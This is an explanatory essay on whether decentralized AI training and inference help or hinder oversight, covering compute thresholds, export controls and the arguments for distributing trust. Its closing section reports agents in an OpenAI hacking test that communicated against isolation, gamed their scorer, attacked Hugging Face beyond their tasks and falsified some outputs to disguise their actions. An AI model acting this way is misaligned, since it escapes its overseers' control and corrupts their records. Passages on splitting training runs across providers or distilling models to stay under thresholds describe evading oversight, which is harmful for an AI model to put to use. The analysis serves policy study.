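# Does decentralizing AI training and inference help or hinder oversight of dangerous capabilities?

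## The kinds of decentralization and the jobs of oversight

Decentralized AI is a loose term for ways of building and running artificial intelligence that do not depend on one company's data centers. Around 2024, startups began training language models on computers spread across several continents. The idea attracts people with different aims, such as using idle hardware or preventing a few firms from owning the technology. It also worries people, because most plans for overseeing the strongest AI systems assume that those systems come from a few large, visible facilities. Researchers disagree about what would happen to oversight if that assumption no longer held.

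### Models, training and danger

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes examples while an algorithm measures how far its output is from the desired one and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, the stage that requires the most computation, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Post-training, which requires less computation, then refines the model for particular uses. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

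Inference is the use of a finished model, in which a computer applies the fixed weights to a user's request to produce an answer. Answering one person takes a tiny fraction of the hardware that training took, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, or alter it with some further training, without repeating the expensive original training or involving the developer. Serving thousands of users at once still takes a cluster of expensive chips.

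A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet. The model has 10 billion weights and learned from 1 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest models of late 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, took about a thousand times more. Because training FLOP roughly tracks what a model can do, some regulatory frameworks attach duties to runs above a set amount, called a compute threshold.

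A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking, help with biological weapons, or autonomous operation against the wishes of the people in charge of the system. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A model's capabilities depend mostly on its weights and hardly at all on how many sites were used to train it.

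### Four things that people spread out

People use "decentralized" to describe four different things about a model: where the hardware is located, who controls the training run, who holds the weights, and who runs the finished model. A model can be decentralized in one of these respects and centralized in all the others.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) thought that policy debate was conflating different things. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, they classified training runs by how many parties contribute computers and how many sites those computers occupy.

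| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized training (Grok 3) | Multi-site training (GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | No known example | Decentralized training (INTELLECT-1) |

Centralized training takes place at one site under one organization, as when xAI trained Grok 3. Multi-site training spreads the run over several distant data centers while one organization coordinates it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Decentralized training uses computers that many independent parties contribute, with no single owner in full control. Nobody has yet trained a model at one site controlled by many parties, but several governments could, for example, each buy chips for a shared data center that none of them could run alone.

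Companies also have different motives from volunteers and startups. Companies spread a run over several sites largely because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues note that the biggest runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and finding several gigawatts in one place is hard. Volunteers and startups pool their machines mostly because they want open models and a counterweight to the largest firms.

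The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Kryś and colleagues call multi-site training "distributed". Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, call it "organizational decentralization" and distinguish it from a "community-driven" kind. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* both use "decentralized" to describe a single developer's linked data centers. A headline about decentralized training may therefore be about one large company, such as Microsoft, training across its own sites.

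INTELLECT-1 fits its category less well than the other two examples fit theirs. Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training as having no central coordinating entity. The run did use machines on three continents, lent by 30 independent sponsors, and the machines merged their updates directly with one another in a ring, without a central server. But *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a project coordinated by one team. That team wrote the software, put every machine on a shared private network, and chose the training data. It also changed the data mixture for the last fifth of the run and went back to a saved copy of the model when four of twelve nodes dropped out at once. Each machine sent a signal to a master store every two seconds, and the system expelled any machine that sent no signal for six seconds.

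Kryś and colleagues call a training run algorithmically centralized if all updates pass through one server, and operationally centralized if an organization assigns the work and monitors the machines. INTELLECT-1 was still operationally centralized, though not algorithmically. Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol has become fully decentralized, and their conference slides list the absence of a central coordinator as still "to be achieved". The roadmap in *Democratizing AI*, from Nous Research, another startup in the field, begins with a test network that admits participants by permission and moves to full decentralization later. Control of a run is therefore a matter of degree, and a practical test for oversight is whether there is anyone a regulator could order to halt it, as there was for INTELLECT-1.

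### Hard cases

Multi-site training means that one company trains a model across several data centers, however far apart they are. Epoch AI sketched an extreme version for the eastern United States, with 23 sites near gas power plants, 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable between them and 10 gigawatts of power. One firm would still own the run, hold the weights and be able to stop the training on its own. A regulator inspecting all 23 sites would therefore deal with only one company.

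That reassurance no longer holds if the company hides what it is doing. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a modest workload. Control is as concentrated as in the 23-site example, but the hardware owners no longer know what they are taking part in.

One organization can train a model in one building and then publish its weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. The training is centralized in every sense, but from the day of release, holding and running the model are decentralized, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

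Openness can begin even earlier, during training. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run whose code, experiments and logs the public can follow as it happens. The model has 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly forty times as much as INTELLECT-1. The foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori gave the computing power, so a run that anybody can watch may still depend on a single donor for its hardware.

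A network of hospitals that jointly trains a model on private patient records is harder to classify. In this method, called federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, who merges them. The number of parties and sites puts it in the same cell as INTELLECT-1, but the training is distributed because the data could not move, and there is usually a strong central coordinator. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, who favor decentralization, think federated learning falls short because the coordinator concentrates control over access in a few hands. An overseer might find it useful to have a coordinator to question, although the coordinator never sees the records the model learned from.

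Inference can be decentralized however the model was trained. People can simply run downloaded weights on their own machines. They can also split a model's layers among strangers' computers, each of which does part of the calculation and passes the result along. A draft specification at the IETF (2026), the internet standards body, describes such a scheme for "independently operated and mutually untrusted participants". With this setup, there may be no provider who sees all the requests and could refuse them.

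AI is much more decentralized in some of these respects than in others. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), the Decentralization Research Center mapped nearly thirty systems, institutions and standards and found working alternatives to concentrated AI everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training.

### Four jobs

Oversight of dangerous capabilities involves detecting that someone is building or using a system, assessing what it can do, restricting who uses it and how, and stopping it. Governments and outside evaluators do some of this work, and developers do much of it themselves.

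Detection comes first, because nobody can test a model without knowing that it exists. Overseers can look for chip purchases, electricity use or unusual network traffic. A training run that draws 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, is hard to conceal. Assessment then requires access to the model, preferably before release. AISI, for instance, tests models on cyber ranges. Experts build a simulated computer network, arrange its weaknesses into a chain of attacks, and measure how far a model gets by itself. The ranges lack the active defenders of a well-guarded real network, so success on a range does not prove that a model would succeed against such a network. A test may also miss a capability that a model has, because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report.

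Restricting a model requires control of either its weights or the hardware they run on. A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, close accounts or withhold the model from the public. Stopping a model requires this control over every working copy. Kryś and colleagues call the ability to stop a model "shutdownability", and they worry about it most in networks where the machines reorganize and keep running after any one of them drops out.

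The same kind of decentralization can make one of these jobs possible and another impossible. Publishing a model's weights lets any university laboratory assess it, but nobody can then recall it. The coordinator of the hospital network can stop a training run but cannot inspect its data. A single verdict on whether decentralization is good for oversight would have to add up different kinds of gains and losses.

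### Compared with what?

Whether decentralization helps or hinders oversight depends on what it is compared with. Comparing an unruly volunteer network with a regulator who inspects every data center, tests every model and shuts systems down when necessary can exaggerate the harm from decentralization. No government ran such a regime when Bengio and colleagues reviewed the situation in February 2026. Twelve companies had published or updated their own safety frameworks during 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary, and a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law. A government could inspect a large data center, but that doesn't mean anyone does, or that anyone tests the model inside.

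Singh and colleagues, who advocate decentralized AI, expect a decentralized ecosystem to bring more transparency and less risk that one compromised component causes a catastrophe. But this ecosystem is an ideal that does not exist yet, and their own list of open problems includes anonymous participants who poison the model or plant hidden functions in it. A fair comparison would set decentralized projects as they work today against centralized AI as companies run it and governments regulate it today.

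Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, which is the risk that a release or method adds beyond what people could already do without it. By that standard, INTELLECT-1 added almost none, since far stronger open-weight models were already free to download. But the baseline can change. In September 2026, Mozilla put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at about four months. If the companies that now publish weights stopped, a decentralized network that trained a middling model would add much more risk than it does today.

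Some of the dispute remains even when both sides accept the same facts. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) says governments can govern AI through hardware because computing power is concentrated, and it recommends decentralized training because it "attacks this bottleneck directly". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats decentralized training as a threat because most schemes for monitoring AI assume centralized, identifiable data centers, an assumption it describes as "increasingly fragile". Both papers agree that large computing clusters are a chokepoint, which few parties control and nearly everyone must pass through, and that decentralized training offers a way around it. The two sides disagree about whether to be more afraid of the few who control the chokepoint or the many who would get past it.

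Advocates of decentralization claim that spreading AI among many parties makes it safer because the public does not have to trust any single company or state. Critics claim that it removes the points where governments and developers can detect, test, restrict and stop a dangerous system.

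## How concentrated hardware gives governments leverage

The critics' case starts from a physical difference. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model and send them abroad in minutes, whereas a hall full of AI chips is heavy, expensive and hungry for electricity, and its owner can unplug it. If nobody can build dangerous AI without such halls, a government that can reach the halls can oversee the AI. The argument needs four premises:

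1. Dangerous capabilities need very large amounts of computing power, or compute.
2. Compute on that scale sits in few, visible places.
3. Those places have identifiable owners within some government's reach.
4. Governments use that reach competently and legitimately.

Critics of decentralized training worry that it would undermine premises 2 and 3, because a run spread across many machines might be neither visible nor under one owner. Whether such runs can grow large enough to matter is a separate engineering dispute. Advocates of decentralization mostly reject premise 4 and do not want any government to have this leverage. Premise 1 gets less attention, but it could fail even if companies kept training every model in a single building. Hardware would then give governments less leverage than either side assumes.

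### What makes hardware governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the fullest case that concentrated hardware gives governments leverage, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They find compute easier to govern than the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Five of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

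Compute is detectable because it is bulky. AI supercomputers have held tens of thousands of chips, drawn up to dozens of megawatts and cost as much as several billion dollars, and their builders have needed permits and a power allocation. By one estimate, only about 140 data centers of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. But a training run is harder to find than a building, because most large data centers do mainly ordinary computing and satellite images do not show what the machines are working on. To learn that, a government needs records from the owner, who must be able to tell AI work from everything else. A determined owner could also put the machines underground or inside another industrial site.

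Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, by disconnecting it if necessary. A chip that is busy with one customer's work is also unavailable to other customers. Once an algorithm is published, however, it is hard to keep anyone from using it, and one person's use doesn't limit another's. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, and Sastry and colleagues expect similar trouble for anyone who tries to keep AI algorithms from spreading.

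Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed to estimate what a cluster could train. Nobody can make a comparable estimate from a list of a company's researchers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If training achieves 40 percent of that, 20,000 H100s would need about five months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

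The supply chain is concentrated because very few firms can do the hardest steps. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan had roughly 90 percent of the contract manufacturing of advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics chips. Those shares may have changed since, but new entrants cannot catch up quickly because the lithography machines alone took decades to develop.

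Governments could instead regulate only the use of AI, not its development, as they do with most products. Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate use as well, but they think this alone would fail against the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on little hardware, so nobody can find every copy, and thieves may steal weights that a developer never published. Shutting down a model may also come too late, because someone who had already used it to design a pathogen would still have the design.

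The hardware's physical bulk and short list of suppliers support premise 2. An owner's power to exclude users supports premise 3, since a government can order the owner to use that power. None of the four properties supports premise 1, which is based on scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase its size, data and compute.

### Thresholds in Europe and California

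Because compute is countable, legislators can write a number into a law. The six-operations rule that gave the size of INTELLECT-1 is usually written as

C = 6ND

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the arithmetic of a training step. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To work out the correction, it performs about four more, because it must calculate how the error depends on the signals inside the network and also how it depends on the parameters.

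Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ and California's is 10²⁶, so the run is 3.6 times the European threshold and a little more than a third of the Californian one. With the same data, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, N is the number in use, which is why Open Athena's Marin model, despite its size, reaches only a quarter of the European threshold.

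By the same calculation, about 10,500 H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed would finish the run in 100 days. Their servers would draw about 13 megawatts before cooling, based on the power figure that Sastry and colleagues use. The largest runs draw 100 megawatts or more, so this one would be much easier to overlook. Premises 1 and 2 may therefore hold at different scales, because a model can be well over a legal threshold while its data center is still fairly inconspicuous.

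The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. It can also demand technical documents and order a company to correct a fault. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may also apply to models that companies keep in-house.

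The European rule relies heavily on premise 1, since it uses the number of operations to determine which models get attention. It also relies on premise 3, but in an unusual form. The Commission needs only a provider that wants European customers and can receive an order. It does not have to control the data center, which may well be in Texas. If a network with no owner trained a model, the Commission would have no one to send an order to.

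Providers report themselves to the Commission, but without premise 2 it has little means of catching one that doesn't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the European threshold, like the earlier American one, relied on figures from developers, with no independent technical check. In the summer of 2026, for example, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counts 36 staff in the Commission's evaluation unit, which is relevant to premise 4.

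California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Like the European rule, the law depends on premise 1 and an identifiable company, but its thresholds for both are much higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a federal threshold of 10²⁶ in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

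### Export controls and the idea of a cap

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for certain chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include a laboratory check of every shipment and a cap on volume at half of what the maker ships of that product to American users.

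The older controls left a large gap because a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them in a third country and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close that gap. It requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant compute to companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centers that already sold such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or risk losing future supplies. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials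 see a high risk of diversion, though companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 chips would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and nearly four years to train the 400-billion-parameter model. The threshold is therefore far below what a leading developer uses.

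The drafters seem to have anticipated dispersal, because the limit applies to the combined total of all "linked data centers", meaning facilities that a network joins into a unified whole. It is less clear how the limit applies if a customer rents from several unconnected providers, each below the limit, and links the machines itself. That would be the compute structuring that Kryś, Sharma and Egan warned about, and training methods that need little communication between machines make it easier.

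Export controls depend on premises 2 and 3 more than any threshold does. They work only while a few firms, all within reach of Washington and its allies, make the chips, and while officials can track the chips after sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the controls provide no way to verify who uses a chip or to detect diversion through third countries. However, they require only a weaker version of premise 1, that more compute gives a developer an advantage. Nobody has to say at which point a model becomes dangerous. For this reason, Kryś and colleagues expect the controls to stay relevant even if decentralized training spreads. Decentralized methods change how developers connect their chips but do not reduce the number they need. The researchers suggest extending the controls to memory speed and to the networking equipment inside servers.

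The controls are a narrow form of oversight, though, because they restrict only one group of developers and do not require anyone to assess a model. The November rule also removed the previous administration's January 2025 control on exporting model weights, which nobody had enforced, so the remaining controls mostly concern hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it did not write.

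A worldwide cap on training would go furthest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one such proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, which combines a limit on training FLOP with chip registries and licenses that the hardware checks. Another proposal would create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These ideas are still on paper or in early talks, and they rely on devices in the chips that do not yet exist in a dependable form. The nearest diplomatic effort is more modest, since it would involve monitoring rather than a cap. In October 2026, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland, Norway and twenty other countries wanted an international body to monitor AI safety, with the EU's support and against American resistance.

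A cap needs all four premises in their strongest form. Its designers would have to be confident that little below the line is dangerous, that no state can hide a large cluster, that every state with enough chips has joined, and that nobody will use the inspections for commercial or military gain. The standard is this high because if a cap misses a dangerous model, every country that kept to the agreement has given something up without preventing the danger, whereas a national threshold that misses one leaves a single regulator failing to examine it. Sastry and colleagues discuss caps among many other options and disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

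### Does danger need large compute?

Even defenders of compute thresholds call compute a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of three imperfect correlations: compute with prediction error, error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. A small fall in error can bring what looks like a jump in some ability, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A specialized model, such as one for military use, may be dangerous with very little compute.

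This leverage also weakens over time. Algorithms and data improve, so the same ability takes less compute to train every year. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a critical essay from late 2024, noted that models with 8 billion parameters had matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within eighteen months of its launch. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourteenth of the European threshold of 10²⁵. Such models may not match GPT-4 at everything, but a threshold set just below GPT-4's training compute would have missed them. Compute is also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that renting the chips for 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and they cite a doubling of operations per dollar every 2.1 years. At that pace, the price would fall below $2 million by late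 2028, and many more organizations could afford to cross the threshold.

Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens of text. Generating each token requires only the forward calculation, at two operations per parameter, so the text takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on that text adds 3.6 × 10²³. Under a recital in the AI Act, the student's total should include the generation of synthetic data. That total is still only about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, because it does not include the teacher's own training. How much of the teacher's ability the student would pick up depends on the task.

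Post-training produces a similar mismatch without a second model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore perform like one at the European threshold while its official total barely rose. The European recital and the Californian law both count post-training compute, but that does little good if the gain in performance is out of proportion to the compute added. The fine-tuning figures predate the heavy use of compute for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model practices tasks and gets a score, so the official totals of newer models may rise more.

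Capability can grow even after training has stopped. A user can give a reasoning model more time to work on a problem, or run many copies and pick the best answer, without changing the weights or the total compute used in training. According to Hyperdimensional, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably have escaped SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill that preceded SB 53, although its sponsors meant the bill to cover the next generation of leading models.

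This last weakness affects training thresholds much more than hardware controls. Long reasoning and thousands of parallel copies also need chips, and the November export rule explicitly concerns compute for running advanced models as well as training them. A government that controlled access to large clusters would therefore keep some hold on capability growth that it would miss by watching only training runs. Small distilled models are harder to oversee with either approach.

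Followers can also only do so much with these shortcuts, because a distilled model needs a teacher model that somebody has already trained. The 8-billion-parameter models arrived a year and a half after GPT-4. Premise 1 is therefore more believable as a claim about the first model to reach a new dangerous capability than as a claim about every later model that has it. In that form, it implies that governments get advance notice of the capability but not lasting control over it. They can use that notice to test the first model and prepare defenses before cheaper versions appear.

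### The first-filter defense

Heim and Koessler want the 10²⁵ threshold to serve as an "initial filter". Evaluators would test what any model above it can do, and the results would determine what safeguards the model needs. Defenders of thresholds have not claimed that the number separates safe models from dangerous ones. Other fields use similar filters. In an ecological risk assessment, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and it studies the site in detail only if it does.

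The main reason to filter models by training compute is that a developer can estimate it from the planned model size and data before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model or count its users. A regulator can then ask for good security before there are any weights to steal. Cloud companies can check the estimate against their own records without seeing the customer's data or code. Developers also can't easily cheat by using less compute, because with the same algorithms that produces a weaker model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts much of the criticism of thresholds but still recommends repairing them rather than abandoning them, because they identify potentially dangerous systems easily, if imperfectly, in advance.

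This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a false alarm leads only to some paperwork and a round of tests. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the line never undergoes the tests that would have revealed the danger. Heim and Koessler recognize this and suggest adding other criteria, such as the results of capability evaluations or the number of users, as compute becomes less informative. But evaluators can apply those only after somebody has built the model and brought it to their attention, so these criteria don't provide the early warning that made compute attractive.

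Changing the compute threshold does not remove the difficulty. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower it as algorithms improve and to raise it as cheaper compute lets ever smaller organizations reach it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation from Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly, but that threshold would no longer cover the 400-billion-parameter model. Lowering it to 10²⁴ would cover the distilled student model, but also Marin, a training run that anyone can already watch.

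## The case for distributing trust

Advocates of decentralization doubt that governments will use the leverage of concentrated hardware well, and they have the same doubt about the companies that own the data centers. Their argument, like that of the critics, needs four premises:

1. A few controllers may misuse AI, hide its dangers or make mistakes.
2. Spreading control among more parties lowers that risk.
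3. Spreading hardware or weights is what spreads control.
4. The gain outweighs the harm from giving bad actors wider access.

Few people in the debate would deny premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to defend, partly because "spreading control" can mean two nearly opposite things.

### What the advocates fear

One reason to distribute trust is the fear that a small group could use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order. A leader whose AI systems do that work no longer needs their consent. A developer might also train a hidden loyalty into models that an army later adopts. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that several independent bodies share access to the strongest systems, a much narrower proposal than giving everyone access.

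*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it from them. States and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that dependence would shrink as AI took over more of the work. This argument gives only limited support to decentralization, because competition is one of the forces that push organizations to replace people. People might therefore lose influence just as quickly in a world with many owners of AI as in a world with few.

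*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) makes the fullest case for decentralized training as a safety measure. Long works at Pluralis Research, a startup that develops such training. He proposes that strangers pool their computers to train a model and receive ownership shares in proportion to the computing they contribute. They would then run the model together and sell access to it.

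Long thinks payment is essential because volunteers have never come close to the scale of a large company. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked in March 2020 at about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could in theory do about 300 times as much. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times as much as Meta's chips would. This shows that payment can bring together hardware and electricity on an enormous scale, but Bitcoin machines cannot train neural networks, so the comparison doesn't show whether enough AI chips exist outside the big companies.

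Long's first safety claim is that a shared network could reduce racing between companies, which take risks because they fear that a rival will get ahead. If the network could gather more computing power than any company, Long argues, there would be more to gain from joining it than from competing with it. Until the network is that large, it is one more competitor, and two such networks could race each other. The payment scheme also creates pressure, because contributors earn a return only if the model turns out useful. Long therefore expects market forces to push them toward the most useful model at the lowest cost. A contributor who wanted to delay a launch for two months of safety tests would have to ask all the others to wait for their returns.

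Long's second claim is that outsiders could analyze a model properly if its developer published the data, design and training methods. Developers keep these secret, so users can see whether a model is helpful but have no guarantee about how it behaves in rare situations. Somebody may have planted a harmful response to such a situation, or one may have emerged unnoticed. Long even speaks of "removing this entire risk category" through publication.

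That claim seems much too strong. A recipe lists what went into a model, and researchers cannot reliably work out from the ingredients what a large model will be able to do. The strangers who do the training may also not follow the recipe. Long concedes that there is no effective way to prove that a contributor to a run on the largest scale did the assigned calculation. As a fallback, he would have contributors put down a deposit, which they lose if a spot check finds a wrong result. Even so, with a public recipe, overseers would know that the run existed and could search the data for material on, say, pathogens before the training ended, which is more than they can usually do now.

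The third claim, shared governance, is closest to the fears about power. Long imagines schools everywhere relying on AI tutors built on a few models. If a pupil asked whether oligopolies are bad, a company in one would have shaped the answer. Smaller countries would have to use models designed and regulated elsewhere, under rules their citizens never chose. In a shared network, these countries could contribute computers and get a say in the design.

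The voting rule determines how much say small contributors would have. Long accepts that participants with more computing power would have more influence, and he notes that the owners of large data centers could join too. Suppose small contributors brought 100,000 H100 chips and one company brought 350,000, the number Meta planned to buy. If votes were proportional to chips, the company would have 78 percent of them. A cap on votes would prevent that, but it would also make contributing chips less attractive, and Long's scheme depends on people wanting to contribute.

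### The Hugging Face break-in

The best recent evidence on premise 1 comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was measuring the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did the work with Redwood Research, another safety organization.

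OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and set up a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that happened to be impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. By July 11 this had grown into an attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway.

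According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model behind most of this was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company.

The incident provides about as strong evidence as a single case can for the part of premise 1 about mistakes. One of the best-funded developers in the world could not contain its own agents and did not notice what they were doing. The incident is not evidence of deliberate misuse. The evidence about hiding dangers is mixed. OpenAI published its own long account and invited outsiders to investigate, but it also decided what they could investigate.

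Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, lists the exclusions in a summary under the same title. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, and the quality of the company's own inquiry and planned repairs. Also out of scope were two facts that OpenAI itself reported: agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise the company's own systems after July 13. The outside report therefore covers one week in detail, and readers must rely on OpenAI's account for the rest.

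The incident also supports the case for centralization, because one company, OpenAI, had run the agents and kept the records. The investigators planned to spend two days in its offices but spent six, returning twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and roughly $400,000 in free use of its models to analyze them. It also deactivated the prototype.

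If the same agents had run on a permissionless network, which anyone with suitable hardware can join, each machine's owner would have held part of the record. Some would have deleted their part, and nobody could have handed over the full record or shut down the model.

An advocate could answer that a network can write everything to a public log, which no company can redact. That would help investigators, but somebody would have to build the log before the accident, and other hackers could learn from a public log of a hacking campaign. The log would also have to withstand tampering. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified outputs, all small tests by agents learning to disguise their actions. The investigators did not see any agent alter the original source of the transcripts. Keeping agents away from their own records is probably harder when the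 records are on strangers' machines.

However, although OpenAI's central position made the investigation possible, it happened only because OpenAI consented. METR took no payment and stands by its findings, but it admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider future invitations.

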